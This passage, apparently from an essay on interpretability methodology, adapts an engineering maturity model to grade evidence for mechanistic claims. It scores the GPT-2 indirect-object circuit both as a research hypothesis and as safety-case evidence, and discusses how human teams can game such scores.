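Another control is to run the whole method on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. If the method finds a tidy mechanism there too, finding one in a trained network is little evidence that the mechanism is real. Such controls rule out empty explanations but can't choose between two good ones, so level 2 also requires a serious rival explanation. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests attaching a "mechanism card" to each explanation that lists its assumptions. It also recommends reporting which mechanisms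 remain compatible with the evidence and which conclusions hold under all of them. Level 3 turns this into a test by allowing a rival to remain if it would lead to the same decision.

The table grades the evidence that a claim is true, so it has no row for whether people understand the explanation. A safety reviewer needs to know both, but the user studies that Barez and colleagues propose would measure understanding better than another row would.

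### How the rows correspond to the PCMM

| Element here | Closest PCMM element | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Representation and geometric fidelity | An engineer knows which bolts the model omits. A network has no parts list that says what each piece is for, and spare parts can hide the effect of removing one. |
| Specificity | Physics and material model fidelity | Engineers start from general laws. Here researchers infer the algorithm from the network, so nothing outside the network supports it. |
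| Method check | Code verification | An exact solution tests the same equations that the code will solve later. A network built to have a known mechanism may differ from one that learned its own. |
| Estimation error | Solution verification | A finer mesh approaches one right answer. There is no perfect ablation to approach. |
| Validation | Model validation | Tests on a network are cheap and exact, but an ablation can put the network into a state that no text produces. |
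| Uncertainty and rival explanations | Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | An engineer can vary a friction coefficient over a range. Rival algorithms are separate stories with no range between them. |
| Domain coverage | None in 2007; two sub-elements for extrapolation in 2013 | Speed and thickness have scales. Nobody has an agreed way to say how far one text lies from another. |

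The first two rows also share a weakness with the PCMM. They describe the claim more than the checks on it, so a team can raise its score by making the claim more detailed without testing it further. The rows are still useful because a vague claim is easy to confirm, but high scores in them mean little if the other five are low.

### A stricter cap on validation

In the PCMM, a team that has checked neither its code nor its numerical error can still score 2 for validation. The table above needs a tighter rule:

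validation score ≤ 1 if the method check or the estimation error is at 0

When Sandia's experimenters dropped a punch on a plate, the plate's strength did not depend on the simulation software, so measuring it could reveal a fault in the code. Interpretability researchers often lack such an independent check. They commonly find a circuit by ablating parts of a network, then confirm it by ablating parts of the same network with the same software and replacement values. A fault in the method can therefore produce both the claim and its confirmation. Writing predictions in advance prevents researchers from choosing a favourable test afterwards, but it does not protect against a shared fault.

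Estimation error also belongs in the rule because we can't tell whether a claim that passed a test would pass it again without knowing how much the result changes with the sample or the ablation.

The obvious counterexample is a prediction about behaviour alone, such as the one Wang and colleagues made about repeated names, which they could check without ablation. That test deserves credit and gets some at level 1, but it can't establish the claim that 26 particular heads are responsible. Someone who only wants to claim that the model looks for repeated names can leave the heads out and doesn't need this table.

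A team can also escape the cap with little work, since one toy network, such as those that Gupta and colleagues built, is enough to raise the method check from 0 to 1. However, the limit of 1 is not based on an experiment, and neither was the cap set by Oberkampf and colleagues.

### Scoring the indirect-object circuit

The first use is as a research hypothesis, meaning a claim good enough to justify further experiments. The second is as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants GPT-2 small to complete referral letters, and offers the circuit as evidence that the model will not confuse the patient with the doctor. (The model is far too old for this, but no other has a better-studied circuit.)

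A project team should set its required levels before anyone scores the evidence. A hypothesis has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, so it needs a 2 for specificity, but it can leave most of the network unexplained. The safety case needs its highest levels in validation and domain coverage, because a failure would affect patients and the letters could contain almost anything.

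The scores below take account of later work by other groups as well as the original study.

| Element | Score | Main reason | Hypothesis needs | Safety case needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | Circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, but the MLP layers are unexplained | 0 | 2 |
| Specificity | 2 | Ordered steps assigned to named heads; no prediction of sizes | 2 | 2 |
| Method check | 0 | No known test of the hand-guided search on a known mechanism | 0 | 2 |
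| Estimation error | 1 | Other groups varied samples and ablations and found a large spread | 1 | 2 |
| Validation | 1 | A good prediction about behaviour, but no pass mark fixed in advance | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty and rival explanations | 1 | Beats random circuits; a serious rival remains | 1 | 2 |
| Domain coverage | 2 for the templates, 1 for letters | Other groups reported failures on individual sentences; all tests used simple templates | 1 | 3 |

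As a research hypothesis, the circuit meets every requirement. As evidence in the safety case, it falls short on six of the seven.

The score for the method check is the most debatable. The automatic method ACDC did well on networks with known mechanisms, and an assessor who considers it much the same as the search by Wang and colleagues could give a 1. But their search relied on people deciding where to look next, which nobody has tested.

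The serious rival explanation is that the 26 heads combine several circuits for different templates, which follows from the work of Wu and colleagues. A researcher could test this by predicting which heads matter for each template.

Only domain coverage has two scores, because it is the only row where the evidence depends directly on the use. Sentences from 15 templates cover those templates well but cover referral letters badly.

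The cap does not lower any score here, since validation is already at 1. But until somebody checks the method, even a well-designed test with predictions fixed in advance would leave validation at 1. The company should therefore check the method first, using a mechanism that the analysts don't already know from the literature.

The company might do better to use the circuit only as a source of test ideas, for which its current maturity levels are enough. Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a kind of text on which an apparently reliable model often fails. Testers could use the same idea to pick difficult letters and then base the safety case on the model's measured performance on them.

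These scores are one reading of the evidence, and the person who set the required levels already knew how the circuit had performed. A fair test would need several assessors to score a claim independently before anyone knew whether it would hold up.

### Is it too early?

Interpretability researchers still disagree about basic measurements, so a maturity table may entrench bad practices. Lan and colleagues answer that they want guidelines anyone can revise, and that waiting will make the field harder to organise. Lin and Liu answer that they only ask researchers to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. Both replies work for a disclosure rule, but less well for maturity levels, which require people to agree on what counts as good. Repeated revisions to the PCMM hurt its adoption at Sandia, even though its field had an established theory of numerical error.

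The objection is right about exploratory work. A journal that demanded a 2 in every row would have rejected the indirect-object paper and lost most of what later researchers learned from it. The objection is much weaker when somebody proposes to act on a claim. A company that cites a circuit when deciding to release a model has already judged the evidence sufficient, and the table only requires the company to show how it reached that judgment.

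Another objection is that if changing a feature fixes the model's behaviour, nobody needs to prove that the feature is what its label says. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real task only if the test ruled out explanations that would work on the test task but fail on the real one. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the data changed. But if the real task can itself be tested thoroughly, the objection is fair and knowing the mechanism may be unnecessary.

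*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers a way to test usefulness and truth together. It reports an experiment on 270 models trained to classify strings of parentheses, which tested whether the models' internal activity on familiar strings could predict their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. A claim that passes such a test is useful even if one objects to its wording.

### What happens when scores become targets

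A team can inflate its score by writing easy predictions, choosing an ablation that favours its claim or describing the mechanism at length. Lin and Liu foresee disclosure sections full of stock phrases, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Hills and colleagues report that inconsistent assessments and an apparent lack of impact persisted at Sandia through two revisions of the PCMM.

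Outside reviewers are the main protection, if they choose the held-out inputs and interventions themselves. They should also check whether a prediction could distinguish the claim from its rivals. "Repeating the second name will cause errors, and repeating the first will not" is a good prediction. "Ablating these heads will reduce performance" is a poor one because ablating many other heads would also reduce it.

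A team can raise several scores by narrowing its claim to a few templates. This form of gaming is harmless, and the team should do it, because the evidence supports the narrow claim better. It becomes a problem if the team then uses the narrow claim for a broad purpose, but the domain row should reveal that. An assessor can score this row strictly without understanding the mechanism.

Level 3 is expensive because it requires people outside the organisation, access to the model and enough time to design new tests. Few academic groups could arrange this for an ordinary paper, so it makes sense only for the handful of claims on which a decision depends.

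### Rare failures behind a good average

Averaging the table's seven rows could hide a method that nobody has checked behind six strong scores. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with this by taking the lowest level among the properties that matter for the question at hand. A seven-row table does not need even that much compression, because a reader can look at all seven scores. A reader given only a minimum of 0 could not tell whether the method or the domain was at fault.

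The other place is the evidence. A faithfulness score averages over inputs, while a safety case may depend on the worst input in a million. Suppose a team tests a claim on n inputs drawn at random from the intended use and finds no failures. The highest failure rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 ÷ n. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.03%, so the claim could still fail about 300 times a day in a service that handles a million similar inputs daily. The calculation no longer applies if the inputs change or if someone deliberately looks for weaknesses.

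For this reason, random testing alone cannot reach level 3 in domain coverage, however large the sample. The level requires either a search aimed at failures or a proven bound. A search that finds no failures may have missed some, so its value depends on the searchers' skill and how long they looked. A proven bound is stronger because it covers every input in its scope, but so far researchers have proved such bounds only for very small networks. An assessor who awards a 3 should therefore record which kind of evidence supports the score and, for a search, how much effort went into it.
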